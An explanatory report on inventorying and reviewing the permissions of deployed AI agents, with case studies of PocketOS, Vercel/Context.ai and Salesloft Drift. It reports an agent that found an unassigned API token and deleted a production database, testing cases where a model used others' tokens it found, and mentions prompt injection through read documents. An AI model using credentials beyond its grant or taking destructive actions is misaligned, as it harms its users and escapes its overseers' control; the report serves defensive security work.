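# Permission inventories and access reviews for deployed AI systems

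## How AI systems get access, and what inventories and reviews do

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. To act, an agent needs access to other systems, such as a mail server, a customer database or a code repository. The organisation that deploys the agent supplies this access, and permission inventories and access reviews help it keep track. A permission inventory records every permission, credential and action capability an agent holds, with an owner and a justification for each. An access review, also called recertification, is a recurring check in which a responsible person keeps, narrows or removes each recorded permission. Companies used both practices for the accounts of employees and ordinary programs long before they had agents.

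### From a request to an action

Suppose an employee asks an agent to save a weekly sales summary in the company's cloud storage. The agent's language model can only produce text, so a surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The runtime gathers the request, relevant memory and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is an executable program with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file or sends an e-mail. The model returns a structured message that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.

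The storage service requires a credential and a permission before it will write the file. The credential is a secret or token, such as a password, API key or certificate, with which the agent proves that it may use a permission. The permission is a rule in some system that lets an identity perform a given operation on a given resource. Authentication is the check of the identity, and authorization is the check of the rule. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

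Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building and hosting agents, shows how the pieces fit together at run time:

1. The agent invokes its storage tool.
2. The service that runs the agent authenticates to Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of identities, with the credentials of the agent's "blueprint", a template for all agents of one kind.
3. Entra ID issues a token that identifies this particular agent.
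4. The service exchanges that token for another, which works only with Azure Storage.
5. The tool call carries the new token to the storage service, which looks up the agent's roles and grants or denies access.

The service writes the file if an administrator has given the agent the role "Storage Blob Data Contributor" on the storage account. Otherwise, the call fails, no matter how the employee phrased the request.

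An action capability is something the agent can do with its permissions and tools, and it can be much broader than a permission's name suggests. Write access to a storage account lets the agent save a sales summary, but it may also let the agent overwrite last year's financial records if they are kept in the same place. An inventory that copies role names from an administration console will leave this out, so the record also needs a plain description of what the agent's access could lead to.

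### The agent's own identity and a user's access

In the storage example, the agent acted under its own identity. Microsoft calls this "unattended" operation. No user takes part, and the agent's own roles and policies determine what it can reach. In "attended" operation, the agent works on behalf of a user. The user signs in, and the service exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. The agent can then reach only what the user is allowed to open and has consented to let it access.

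An agent with its own identity has the same access whoever is using it, so a junior employee might obtain through it a document that she could not open herself. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary acts with authority that the requester lacks. An agent with delegated access avoids this problem, but its permissions change with the user. It may have access to little when a trainee signs in and to the whole payroll when the finance director does, so no single list of its permissions will describe both cases.

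Many agents mix the two kinds of access. One agent can use its own identity for storage and a user's for mail. Microsoft wrote in a July 2026 article on agent security that teams "consistently fail to answer cleanly" the question of whose access an agent is using. This causes the most trouble after an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but cannot show who authorised the action or under what role. An inventory should therefore record, for each permission, whether the agent uses its own identity or a user's.

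### Roles, API keys and OAuth grants

A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to an identity within a given scope. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the scope can be one storage account, a group of resources or an entire subscription, and the same role is far more dangerous across a subscription than on one storage account. Roles are comparatively easy to inventory because an administrator can have the system list them.

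An API key is a long string that a service issues and a program sends with its requests. The service generally accepts the key from whoever presents it, so anyone with a copy has the same access. Keys also tend to be kept outside the directory where administrators look for roles. Only some Foundry tools support the agent identity described above. Others may use key-based authentication, and a list of the agent's roles will not show what those keys give access to.

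OAuth is the usual way to connect an application to an account in another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard's main text, describes the practice it replaced. Users gave their passwords to outside applications, which stored them, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than they needed. A user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. With OAuth, the user approves the connection and the application receives a separate token. Hardt's example is a printing service that fetches a customer's protected photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in at an authorization server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token, so the service never receives her password.

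An OAuth grant is a user's or administrator's approval for one application to act on an account in another. Each access token issued under the grant has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of resources and operations it permits. Google's developer guide gives the example of a token for Google Calendar that does not give access to Google Contacts. OAuth also lets an application obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user present, and unattended agents rely on this.

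Access tokens expire, but the grant usually lasts longer because the application can use a refresh token, a second credential that the authorization server may issue with the access token. When the access token stops working, the application sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, without the user seeing a prompt or approving anything. The server may also issue a new refresh token.

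Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that a refresh token only produces access tokens within an existing authorization and does not renew the authorization itself. That authorization may have no end date, and OAuth 2.0 contains no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire. Under Watson's draft, servers would report two separate limits to applications: how long they may hold a refresh token without using it, and how long the user's approval lasts. In the draft's example, a user approves ten days of access and the server requires an exchange at least every seven. If the application refreshes on day seven, the server reports that three days remain, after which the application must ask the user again. The draft still permits grants with no fixed end.

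Defaults in current products vary. On Microsoft's identity platform, most refresh tokens last 90 days, but the platform replaces them with new ones at every use, so an agent that runs daily may never reach the limit. Changing the user's password doesn't end the refresh token of a "confidential client", an application that can keep its own secret on a server, as a hosted agent typically can. That token ends when the user or an administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, or after some kinds of administrator reset. Google's refresh tokens expire after seven days if the developer's project serves external users and still has the status "Testing", unless the application asks only for basic profile data.

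Standing access is access that stays in force until someone removes it. The simplest example is a role assignment with no end date. An OAuth grant that an agent keeps refreshing has much the same effect, even though each access token issued under it is short-lived.

### Effective access

Effective access is everything an agent can in fact do, including through inherited roles, other agents and credentials that it can find. It can exceed the list of permissions assigned to the agent. An invented help-desk agent in Entra ID shows how:

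- Permissions listed on the agent: read user profiles.
- Permissions in its token at run time: read user profiles, post messages to Teams.

The second permission comes from the blueprint. According to Microsoft's explanation of inheritable permissions, a developer marks an application, such as Microsoft Graph (the interface to much of Microsoft 365), as inheritable. An administrator then approves a permission for that application once, on the blueprint's entry in the organisation's directory, and every present and future agent made from the blueprint receives it. When Entra ID issues a token, it merges the inherited permissions with those assigned directly. The inherited permissions are visible only in the token, not on the agent's own entry in the administration console or in the results when an administrator queries that entry through Graph.

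So a diligent reviewer who opens the agent's page would see one harmless permission and approve it. She would look further only if she knew about the blueprint, and the blueprint is not the only other place to check. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists four places where an agent's permissions can be set. Those permissions can also change without anyone editing the agent, because an application marked "all allowed" passes on whatever an administrator later adds to the blueprint.

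Inherited access leaves a trace in the token, but other sources of effective access do not. An agent that can read a code repository can, in practice, also use whatever is opened by an API key that a developer left in the code. Microsoft's July 2026 article describes an agent with access to e-mail, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each of which looks low-risk alone. Together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. No console computes all of this, so an inventory's account of effective access will always be partly an estimate.

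### Least privilege

Reviewers judge a permission by the principle of least privilege, under which an identity should hold only the permissions its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement as one of eight design principles. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone asks whether a privilege has been misused. Teachers still use the original text, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the page for a university course in computer security.

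The idea is slightly older than the paper. Saltzer credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), an internal memo about an operating system that Saltzer helped build. Saltzer had found no serious conflict between the principle and what the system was meant to do. He wrote that most violations seemed to occur "in the name of short-term programming convenience". Microsoft's 2026 article describes the same failing in agent projects, where a team grants a broad administrator role to get a pilot running and never reduces it.

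Excessive permissions persist partly because they don't cause errors. A missing permission does, so someone quickly fixes it, but someone has to look for an excessive one to find it. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observed that normal use does not reveal design flaws that open unwanted paths into a system, because normal users do not try improper paths.

### What an inventory and a review each do

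An inventory records what people know when they grant access. The sales agent's entry might record that the agent can write to a certain storage account through a role held under its own identity, that it needs this access to save a weekly summary, and that the head of sales operations is the owner. The reason for the access is the easiest of these details to lose. Reviewers can look up the role in the system for as long as it exists, but only a person can tell them what it was for, and that person may have left within a year.

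In a review, someone checks whether the reason for a permission still holds. If the company stops producing the summary, the agent's write access becomes a stale permission, one that remains in force after the need for it has ended. The reviewer then removes it from the live system, because editing the inventory does not change the agent's access. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* advises administrators to record why each permission is inheritable and who approved it, and later to audit which permissions agents use and remove the rest.

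Without an inventory, a reviewer has only a list of role names and cannot tell a forgotten experiment from a process that runs once a year when the accounts are closed. Because removing access might break something, approving it is safer for her personally. She also misses any access that isn't listed, such as a stray API key. An inventory without reviews fails more slowly. It is accurate when written but goes out of date as the work changes. Microsoft's article describes a common sequence in which an agent starts with read access to find problems, the team later wants it to fix them too, and someone grants broader access than intended. Unless a reviewer compares the inventory with the systems themselves, it will still list the agent as read-only.

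### Actions chosen at run time

Everything so far applies, more or less, to ordinary software. A payroll program may hold permissions it does not need. But if none of its code deletes records, it will not use a permission to delete them unless it has a serious bug or an attacker takes it over. The code restricts the program more than its permissions do, and a reviewer can read that code.

An AI agent built on a language model has no fixed list of actions. Surapani and colleagues contrast earlier software agents, which had predefined sets of actions, with these newer agents, which turn a goal into a plan, select tools from written descriptions and revise the plan as results come back. Pirch and colleagues note that even the same "skill", an add-on that describes how to do a particular job, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. Written instructions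 are also weak limits, because the model receives them as text and later text can override them, including text that an attacker has placed in an e-mail or document for the agent to read.

An agent can therefore use a permission that no one intended it to use. If the sales agent's role also allows deletion and the storage account is full, the agent might delete old files as a sensible step towards saving the new summary, without any malice, malfunction or outside attack. The deploying organisation can limit the agent's options by exposing only a few approved tools, as Microsoft recommends. This works less well when one of them is a general tool, such as a command line, which lets the agent do almost anything allowed by the credentials it can reach.

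A reviewer can conclude less from an agent's clean record than from a conventional program's. If a payroll program runs for a year without deleting anything, that is fairly good evidence that it does not delete. The same record for an agent shows only that the model has not yet met a situation in which it chose to delete something, so the reviewer still has to ask what would happen if it did.

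## PocketOS, April 2026: a token that could do more than its owners knew

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working for the company deleted the production database that served its paying customers. The agent used a credential that PocketOS had created for a minor chore and had never given to the agent. A list of the access PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would not have included this credential.

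### The deletion and the recovery

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored PocketOS's data. Crane gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
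2. It ran into a "credential mismatch", which Crane doesn't describe further, and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage on which a database sits.
3. It needed access to Railway for this, so it searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of PocketOS's services) with Railway's command-line tool.
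4. It sent Railway's API a single request, which contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume. Railway asked for no confirmation. The volume held the production data.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

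Railway restored the data on Sunday. It did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The API request had also triggered deletion of the customer's own backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, since Railway's *Backups* help page has the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specified which copy the restored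 data came from.

### Which facts rest on whose word

Crane and Abdelwahab print the same request, so the central fact does not depend on anything the agent wrote. They also agree that the agent found the token on its own. Cooper's statement to ABC News is misleading on this point because it described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered a narrower token. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", meaning that each has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied that "the right scope existed", though he conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced too broad a token. Railway offered three types of API token. An account token gives access to everything its owner can reach, a workspace token to one team's resources, and a project token to one environment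 in one project. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment.

But these types limit only where a token works. Railway documents no type that limits what a token can do there, such as one that can change domains but not delete volumes. Its separate OAuth route, for outside applications, does have levels of permission. If the domains belonged to production services, even a project token would have needed access to the production environment. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

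Cursor's account of the incident is largely missing. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a different incident, a staff member advised users to require manual approval for destructive commands and wrote that engineers knew of "this class of issue". Crane did not say whether his team had set Cursor to run commands without approval.

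Much of the public discussion focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, had not checked, and had broken its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat such details with skepticism. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text of the conversation, and it may be only a plausible story. The guess about staging fits the request, which named no environment, but Crane's post does not include a session log that could confirm it. One of the rules the agent quoted as broken prohibits destructive "git commands", but these are commands to a system for tracking versions of code and do not include deleting a volume.

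None of this uncertainty matters much for an inventory, because the token would have permitted the deletion whatever the agent's reason.

### Intended purpose and tested authority

If PocketOS had asked Crane to list the company's credentials the week before, he would presumably have described this one as a token for managing domains. That would have correctly stated the token's purpose, but not everything it had permission to do.

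| | What the purpose suggested | What the token allowed on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Add and remove domains | Any API action open to the account's owner |
| Reach | PocketOS's web addresses | Every project in every workspace of the account |
| Worst result | A service loses its address | Production data and visible backups disappear |
| Undo | Add the domain again | None for the customer |

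An inventory therefore needs to list a credential's purpose and its authority separately, and whoever fills in the authority shouldn't infer it from the purpose. If a credential can do much more than its purpose requires, that is reason enough to replace or move it.

The "undo" row is easy to get wrong. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. An administrator who had tried a deletion in the dashboard could reasonably have assumed that the grace period applied everywhere. Agents mostly use the API, so that is the path to check. Railway has since added the same grace period to API deletions (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The token's authority didn't change, but the worst damage it can do is now much less severe. An entry from April would now be out of date, so each entry needs the date of its last check.

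### Finding out what a credential can do

Nobody can tell what a token permits by looking at it. Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security points out that a string in source code doesn't show whether the key can only read a hundred repositories or also write to them. To find out, the organisation has to consult the provider's documentation, work out the answer from the provider's access rules, or try the token.

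The documentation is the easiest place to start. Railway's current guide, *Public API*, lists the token types in a table and explains that an account token can perform any API action its owner is authorised to perform. Someone who finds a token in a file still has to work out which type it is.

A harmless test call can reveal a token's type. In Railway's API, a "query" only reads data, while a "mutation" changes something. The query `me` returns the name and e-mail address of the token's owner, and it works only with an account token. If PocketOS had sent this query with its domain token, the reply would have contained a name and an address, and the table would have shown what an account token can do. A refusal would have pointed to a narrower type, which similar queries for workspaces and projects can identify. The tester has to read the whole reply, because Railway returns the status code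 200, normally a sign of success, even when it denies permission. A script that checked only the code would record access that the token does not have.

Some questions can be answered only by making a call that changes something, and `volumeDelete` should not be tested on production. It is safer to open a separate account with no real data, create a token of the same type, attach a volume with a few backups, and delete the volume through the API. Before the incident, this test would have shown within minutes that Railway asked for no confirmation, offered no undo and stopped listing the backups. The test shows what that type of token can do, but the tester still needs the `me` query to find the real token's type. The user's role in the test account should also match the real one, since a Railway employee or volunteer wrote on the company's forum that tokens should inherit their user's access.

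Truffle Security automates part of this work in TruffleHog, a credential scanner. According to *Self-discovery analyzers*, the tool infers permissions from response headers, makes calls that change nothing, and sends deliberately malformed requests to operations that would change something. If the service returns a permission error, the key cannot perform the operation. If the only error is about the malformed request, the key probably can. Testing with malformed requests works only if the service checks permission before it checks the form of the request.

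On the large cloud platforms, policy evaluation is often better than trial calls, because written rules determine a key's authority and a program with access to those rules can compute it. But the rules sit in several places. Truffle Security explains that an access key on Amazon's cloud can draw permissions from policies, from groups and from roles its holder may assume. On Google's cloud, a key can inherit access from the organisation, the folder and the project. Truffle Security's tool for Amazon follows such roles for only one step, so it could miss permissions gained through a longer chain. Policy evaluation would have added little at Railway, where the token's type and its owner's role largely determined what the token could do.

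### Credentials that nobody assigned

All these checks depend on someone having listed the credential. PocketOS had not assigned the domain token to the agent, so a complete inventory of assigned access would have omitted it. But the agent could read the file containing the token, so the token was part of its effective access.

*Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, Claudius Papirus's video about the model's safety assessment, describes two similar cases from Anthropic's internal testing. In one, the model was asked to propose a code change on GitHub but was not logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used it, when it should have asked the user. In the other, it lacked a tool for an internal knowledge base and used a Slack token it found on the machine. An organisation that runs such a model should expect it to use credentials it finds, at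 least some of the time.

The inventory should therefore start with a search of everything the agent can read. Someone logs in with the agent's operating-system account, on the same machine or in the same container, and looks through all the files and settings it can read: project folders, configuration files, environment variables, command histories and the output of earlier builds. TruffleHog can do much of this. By its own description, it recognises more than 800 kinds of secret and can check whether each still works, but it analyses the permissions of only about 20 kinds. People have to work out the permissions of the rest by the methods above. Attackers run the same scan, and Elastic's rule *Credential Access via TruffleHog Execution* raises an alarm when it detects one, so whoever does the search should warn the security team first.

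A search for strings that look like tokens will miss some access. When a developer logs in with Railway's command-line tool, the tool saves a session on the machine, and an agent running there can use the tool under the developer's login. Railway recommends this setup for coding agents. The session belongs in the agent's inventory too, even though nobody created a token.

If the agent has a use for a credential found in the search, the owner records it with its purpose and tested authority. Otherwise, the owner revokes it or moves it somewhere the agent cannot read. Deleting a token in Railway's settings takes effect immediately, but deleting only the file that contains it may leave working copies elsewhere. An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read years of forgotten files, so running it in a container that holds only the current project makes the search for credentials much shorter.

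Restricting team members' access does not limit what tokens can reach either. Railway can limit which projects each member of a workspace can open. Railway's *Access groups* explains that workspace tokens still reach every project after an administrator turns this feature on, and advises customers to review the tokens they have issued at the same time.

### Could a record have helped without a warning?

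Crane's defence is that PocketOS could not have known what the token could do. "Railway's token-creation flow gave us no warning", he wrote, and the company "would never have stored it" had it known. If he is right, an inventory would have repeated the company's mistake about the token's permissions.

The defence is fair when applied to the screen where Crane created the token. In January 2026 Railway had described customers who created tokens for other platforms and had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". But Railway's *Public API Reference*, an older documentation page, explained that a token not tied to a team "will have access to all your resources" and should not be shared. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread by mariocodesforfun on Railway's forum that predates the incident, one user correctly inferred from the documentation that an API key lets its holder read, write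 and delete. Another user asked there for read-only tokens, for more peace of mind when using the command-line tool with AI agents.

The objection holds for an inventory that people fill in from memory. Crane would have written "domains", a reviewer would have found that reasonable, and the token would have stayed where it was. Because no one would have thought to test a token that seemed harmless, the check has to cover every credential the agent can reach. An owner who cannot establish what a credential allows should write "unknown" and treat it as covering the whole account.

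An accurate entry could have stopped the request only if someone at PocketOS had acted on it. Railway offered no token limited to domains as a replacement, but PocketOS could have kept the existing token on a machine without an agent, or deleted it after each change and created a new one for the next.

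## Vercel and Salesloft Drift: tokens held by outside AI tools

PocketOS kept its dangerous token in a file on its own machine, where a search could have found it. But when an employee connects an outside AI tool to a work account, the tool's maker stores the token on its own servers, and the employer has only a record that someone approved the connection. Attackers stole such tokens from the software company Salesloft in 2025 and from the startup Context.ai in 2026, and used them to enter other companies' accounts. The victims included Vercel, which had never been a Context.ai customer, and SpyCloud, which by then was no longer a Salesloft customer.

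### How an office tool opened Vercel's systems

Vercel hosts its customers' websites and web applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the startup released a consumer product called AI Office Suite in June 2025. Users signed themselves up, and the product's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications.

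At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The account was part of Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's package of mail, documents and calendars for organisations. Vercel's settings apparently let employees approve such broad access themselves.

In March 2026 an attacker entered Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. One of those tokens seems to have opened Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel's incident bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker took over an employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, moved through Vercel's systems, and read customers' environment variables. These are named settings that a program loads when it runs, and developers often keep API keys and database passwords in them. Marking a variable as "sensitive" prevented anyone from reading it back, and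 the attacker read variables that customers had not marked.

Neither company published which Google permissions "Allow All" covered. A full list would still have omitted the customers' environment variables, which the attacker reached through the employee's Vercel account. Push Security (2026), which sells tools for controlling such connections, points out that a grant from one ordinary user also covers shared drives and colleagues' documents that the user can see. An inventory entry for a grant like this one has to describe the person's access as well as the application's.

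### The timeline, and a date that was wrong by 20 months

The two companies' statements leave gaps that outside researchers and reporters partly fill. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces the intrusion to malware on a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, and the malware collected work passwords and keys. Hudson Rock calls this the likely way in, but Context.ai's statement does not mention it. With the date of the infection from The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* and one event from The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), the sequence is as follows:

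- June 2025: Context.ai releases AI Office Suite.
- Date unknown: a Vercel employee connects it to a work account.
- 17 February 2026: malware infects the Context.ai employee's computer.
- March 2026: an intruder takes tokens from Context.ai. The company detects the intrusion, tells one customer and shuts the product down.
- 27 March: Google removes Context.ai's browser extension from the Chrome Web Store.
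- 10 April: OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked API key. The customer later writes on X that the key had existed only in Vercel. Nobody has confirmed this report.
- 19 April: Vercel and Context.ai disclose the breach.

Some early accounts overstated how long the intrusion lasted. The first version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), dated 20 April, reported that the theft at Context.ai happened in June 2024 and that the attacker had access for 22 months. A day later Trend Micro corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. This token could not have been stolen in June 2024, because the product did not exist until a year later.

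Vercel's discovery of more customer accounts with signs of intrusion also caused confusion. An early description in TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed* (2026) suggested an older breach. In its bulletin, Vercel now separates a few additional victims of the April incident from other accounts that attackers seem to have entered by unrelated means. Vercel does not regard the second group as evidence of an earlier breach of its own systems.

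No source establishes when the employee granted the tool access or last used it. Nudge Security (2026) wrote that the employee had consented "months earlier", but gave neither a date nor evidence. Push Security inferred that the employee had tried the tool and forgotten about it, partly because Vercel was not a registered customer and Context.ai had retired the product. Both reasons are weak, because people use free tools every day without their employer registering for them, and Context.ai describes the shutdown as part of its response to the March intrusion. Its phrase "fully deprecate" may mean that it had begun winding the product down earlier, but the employee could equally have been using it until the shutdown.

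### How many reviews could have caught the grant

The grant was made in June 2025 at the earliest, so at most about nine months passed before the theft. The table assumes that reviews take place on the first day of each month, quarter and calendar year, and that the theft happened after 1 March 2026.

| If the employee made the grant in the middle of | Monthly reviews before the theft | Quarterly | Yearly |
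|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2025 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The results in the yearly column depend heavily on choosing January as the review month. A company that did its yearly review each May could not have caught the grant in any of these cases.

A review would have helped only if the grant was on the reviewer's list and the reviewer could see that one employee had given a consumer product every permission it requested, and that Vercel had no contract with its maker. Those two facts justify asking the employee about the tool. The reviewer could have removed the grant at once if the employee had stopped using the tool, and could reasonably have removed it or asked for a connection with narrower permissions even if the employee still used it every week. A date of last use would have made the decision easier but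 wasn't essential.

The product's closure, the clearest reason for removal, came after the theft. A reviewer in early April might not have known about the theft. Context.ai mentions notifying one customer in March and the other affected users only in April.

### Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Salesloft, a sales software company, bought it in 2024. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their clients and support requests.

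Google's threat researchers describe the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce instances. The attacker counted the records for accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, downloaded them, and then searched them for credentials, including Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Support cases can contain credentials because customers sometimes paste a key into a message when they ask for help. Tenable, a security company among the victims, found that the attacker had access to the subject lines and opening descriptions of some of its customers' cases.

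Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too. Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would take all of Drift offline temporarily, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025).

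*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. Push Security's figure of over 1,000 also includes victims of a breach at another vendor, Gainsight. Vercel estimates in its bulletin that the Context.ai theft could have affected hundreds of users across many organisations, but neither Vercel nor Context.ai names any affected organisation other than Vercel.

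The two incidents also differ in who had approved the access. At Vercel, an individual had connected a free tool. Companies had usually bought Drift and connected it on purpose, so they had far less reason to be surprised that it had access.

### A former customer's token

SpyCloud, which tracks stolen data on criminal markets, was one of the Drift victims. It was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, according to its *Salesloft Drift Incident*, but a Drift token was still connected to SpyCloud's Salesforce records. The attacker probably used the token to read standard customer fields. SpyCloud cut off the token when it learned of the incident, then searched its systems for other traces of the two products and deactivated every integration it found.

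The SpyCloud token is a clear case of a stale permission. It is better evidence for access reviews than the Vercel breach, because nobody outside Vercel knows whether the employee still needed the tool. SpyCloud did not publish the date when it stopped being a customer, so we don't know how many regular reviews might have caught the token, but a check when the contract ended would have been enough.

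It is hard to tell how many other victims were former customers. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a public tracker, summarises the statements of about 30 companies and describes none of them as a former customer. But its summary for SpyCloud doesn't mention that SpyCloud was a former customer, so it may have left this out for other companies too.

A review can also help after a theft, because revoking a grant disables every copy of its tokens, including the thief's. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's client alert, reports Salesloft's finding that intruders were in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If they had the tokens by the end of June, more than five weeks passed before the first known use on 8 August. If SpyCloud had reviewed its grants in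 July, it could have disabled a token that a thief already held. Vercel probably had less time, since Trend Micro dates both the theft and the first use of the token to March.

### Finding grants to outside tools

Narrow permissions would have limited the damage at Vercel, but SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) points out that applying least privilege does not reveal which AI tools a company's employees have connected. The company has to look for those connections, and the best place to start is the service that issues the tokens.

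In Google Workspace, an administrator opens the API controls in the admin console and then the page for managing third-party apps. Hudson Rock describes how to filter "accessed apps" by client ID, an application's fixed identifier. Vercel published the client ID of the AI Office Suite application so that other companies could search for it.

That search would have missed a second grant. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found that Context.ai's browser extension had its own client ID and could read a user's Google Drive files, The Hacker News reported. Both IDs begin with 110671459871, so an administrator who exported the whole list and searched for those digits would have found both. Drift customers faced the same problem. Elastic, a software company, found its Salesforce records untouched, but the attacker may have read one of its mailboxes through Drift Email. Searching for everything a vendor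 has connected is therefore safer than searching for one application.

The app list shows which apps have access, and the log of OAuth events can also show the date of a grant and the user. The log is under "Audit and investigation" in the same console (Borecraft, 2026). According to Trend Micro, Google keeps it for six months by default on many subscription plans. If Vercel had that default, an investigator on 19 April 2026 could have looked back only to mid-October 2025, and a grant from summer 2025 would no longer have been in the log. This may be one reason nobody has published a date. An inventory should include the date of each grant, copied before the log entry expires.

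Google's console would not have listed Drift's connection to Salesforce. Salesforce keeps its own list of connected apps, and other business applications have separate lists, if they have one at all. Push Security reports that organisations have an average of 17 AI applications connected to Microsoft and Google alone, and considerably more connections elsewhere. To find those other connections, the reviewer needs administrator rights in each application, which may be impossible to get when an employee set the application up privately. The connected tool may also have a list. Larsen and colleagues directed Drift customers to the product's settings page, which listed the services they had connected to it.

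Purchasing records are a poor substitute for these lists. Vercel's would not have contained Context.ai, and SpyCloud had presumably dropped Salesloft from its list of current suppliers. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* advises companies to inventory outside applications, paid or unpaid, at regular intervals and rank them by what they can access. Purchasing records are useful, however, for comparison with the technical list. A grant without a current contract belongs either to a free tool or to a former supplier, and the reviewer should ask who still needs it.

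Much of this searching becomes unnecessary if employees cannot create grants without approval. Google Workspace can require an administrator to approve new connections, and Push Security argues that this setting would have prevented the Vercel breach. The approval request, with the employee's reason, can also serve as the first inventory entry. If the administrator approves every request without reading it, the process creates a record but doesn't stop risky connections.

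### Removing them

Context.ai closed the servers behind AI Office Suite in March 2026, but shutting down a product's servers does not by itself revoke its tokens. Google still has the employee's approval on record, so a stolen token can keep working. The attacker may also need the application's own secret to obtain new access tokens, and Nudge Security wrote that the attacker had gained access to such secrets. According to Push Security, neither Vercel nor Context.ai had revoked the access.

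A vendor that retires a product should therefore revoke its users' tokens with Google, Salesforce and every other provider before deleting the servers that store the tokens. Customers should not rely on the vendor to do this. Cancelling a subscription, removing a browser extension or deleting a vendor account may leave the grant in force, so someone has to revoke it at the provider.

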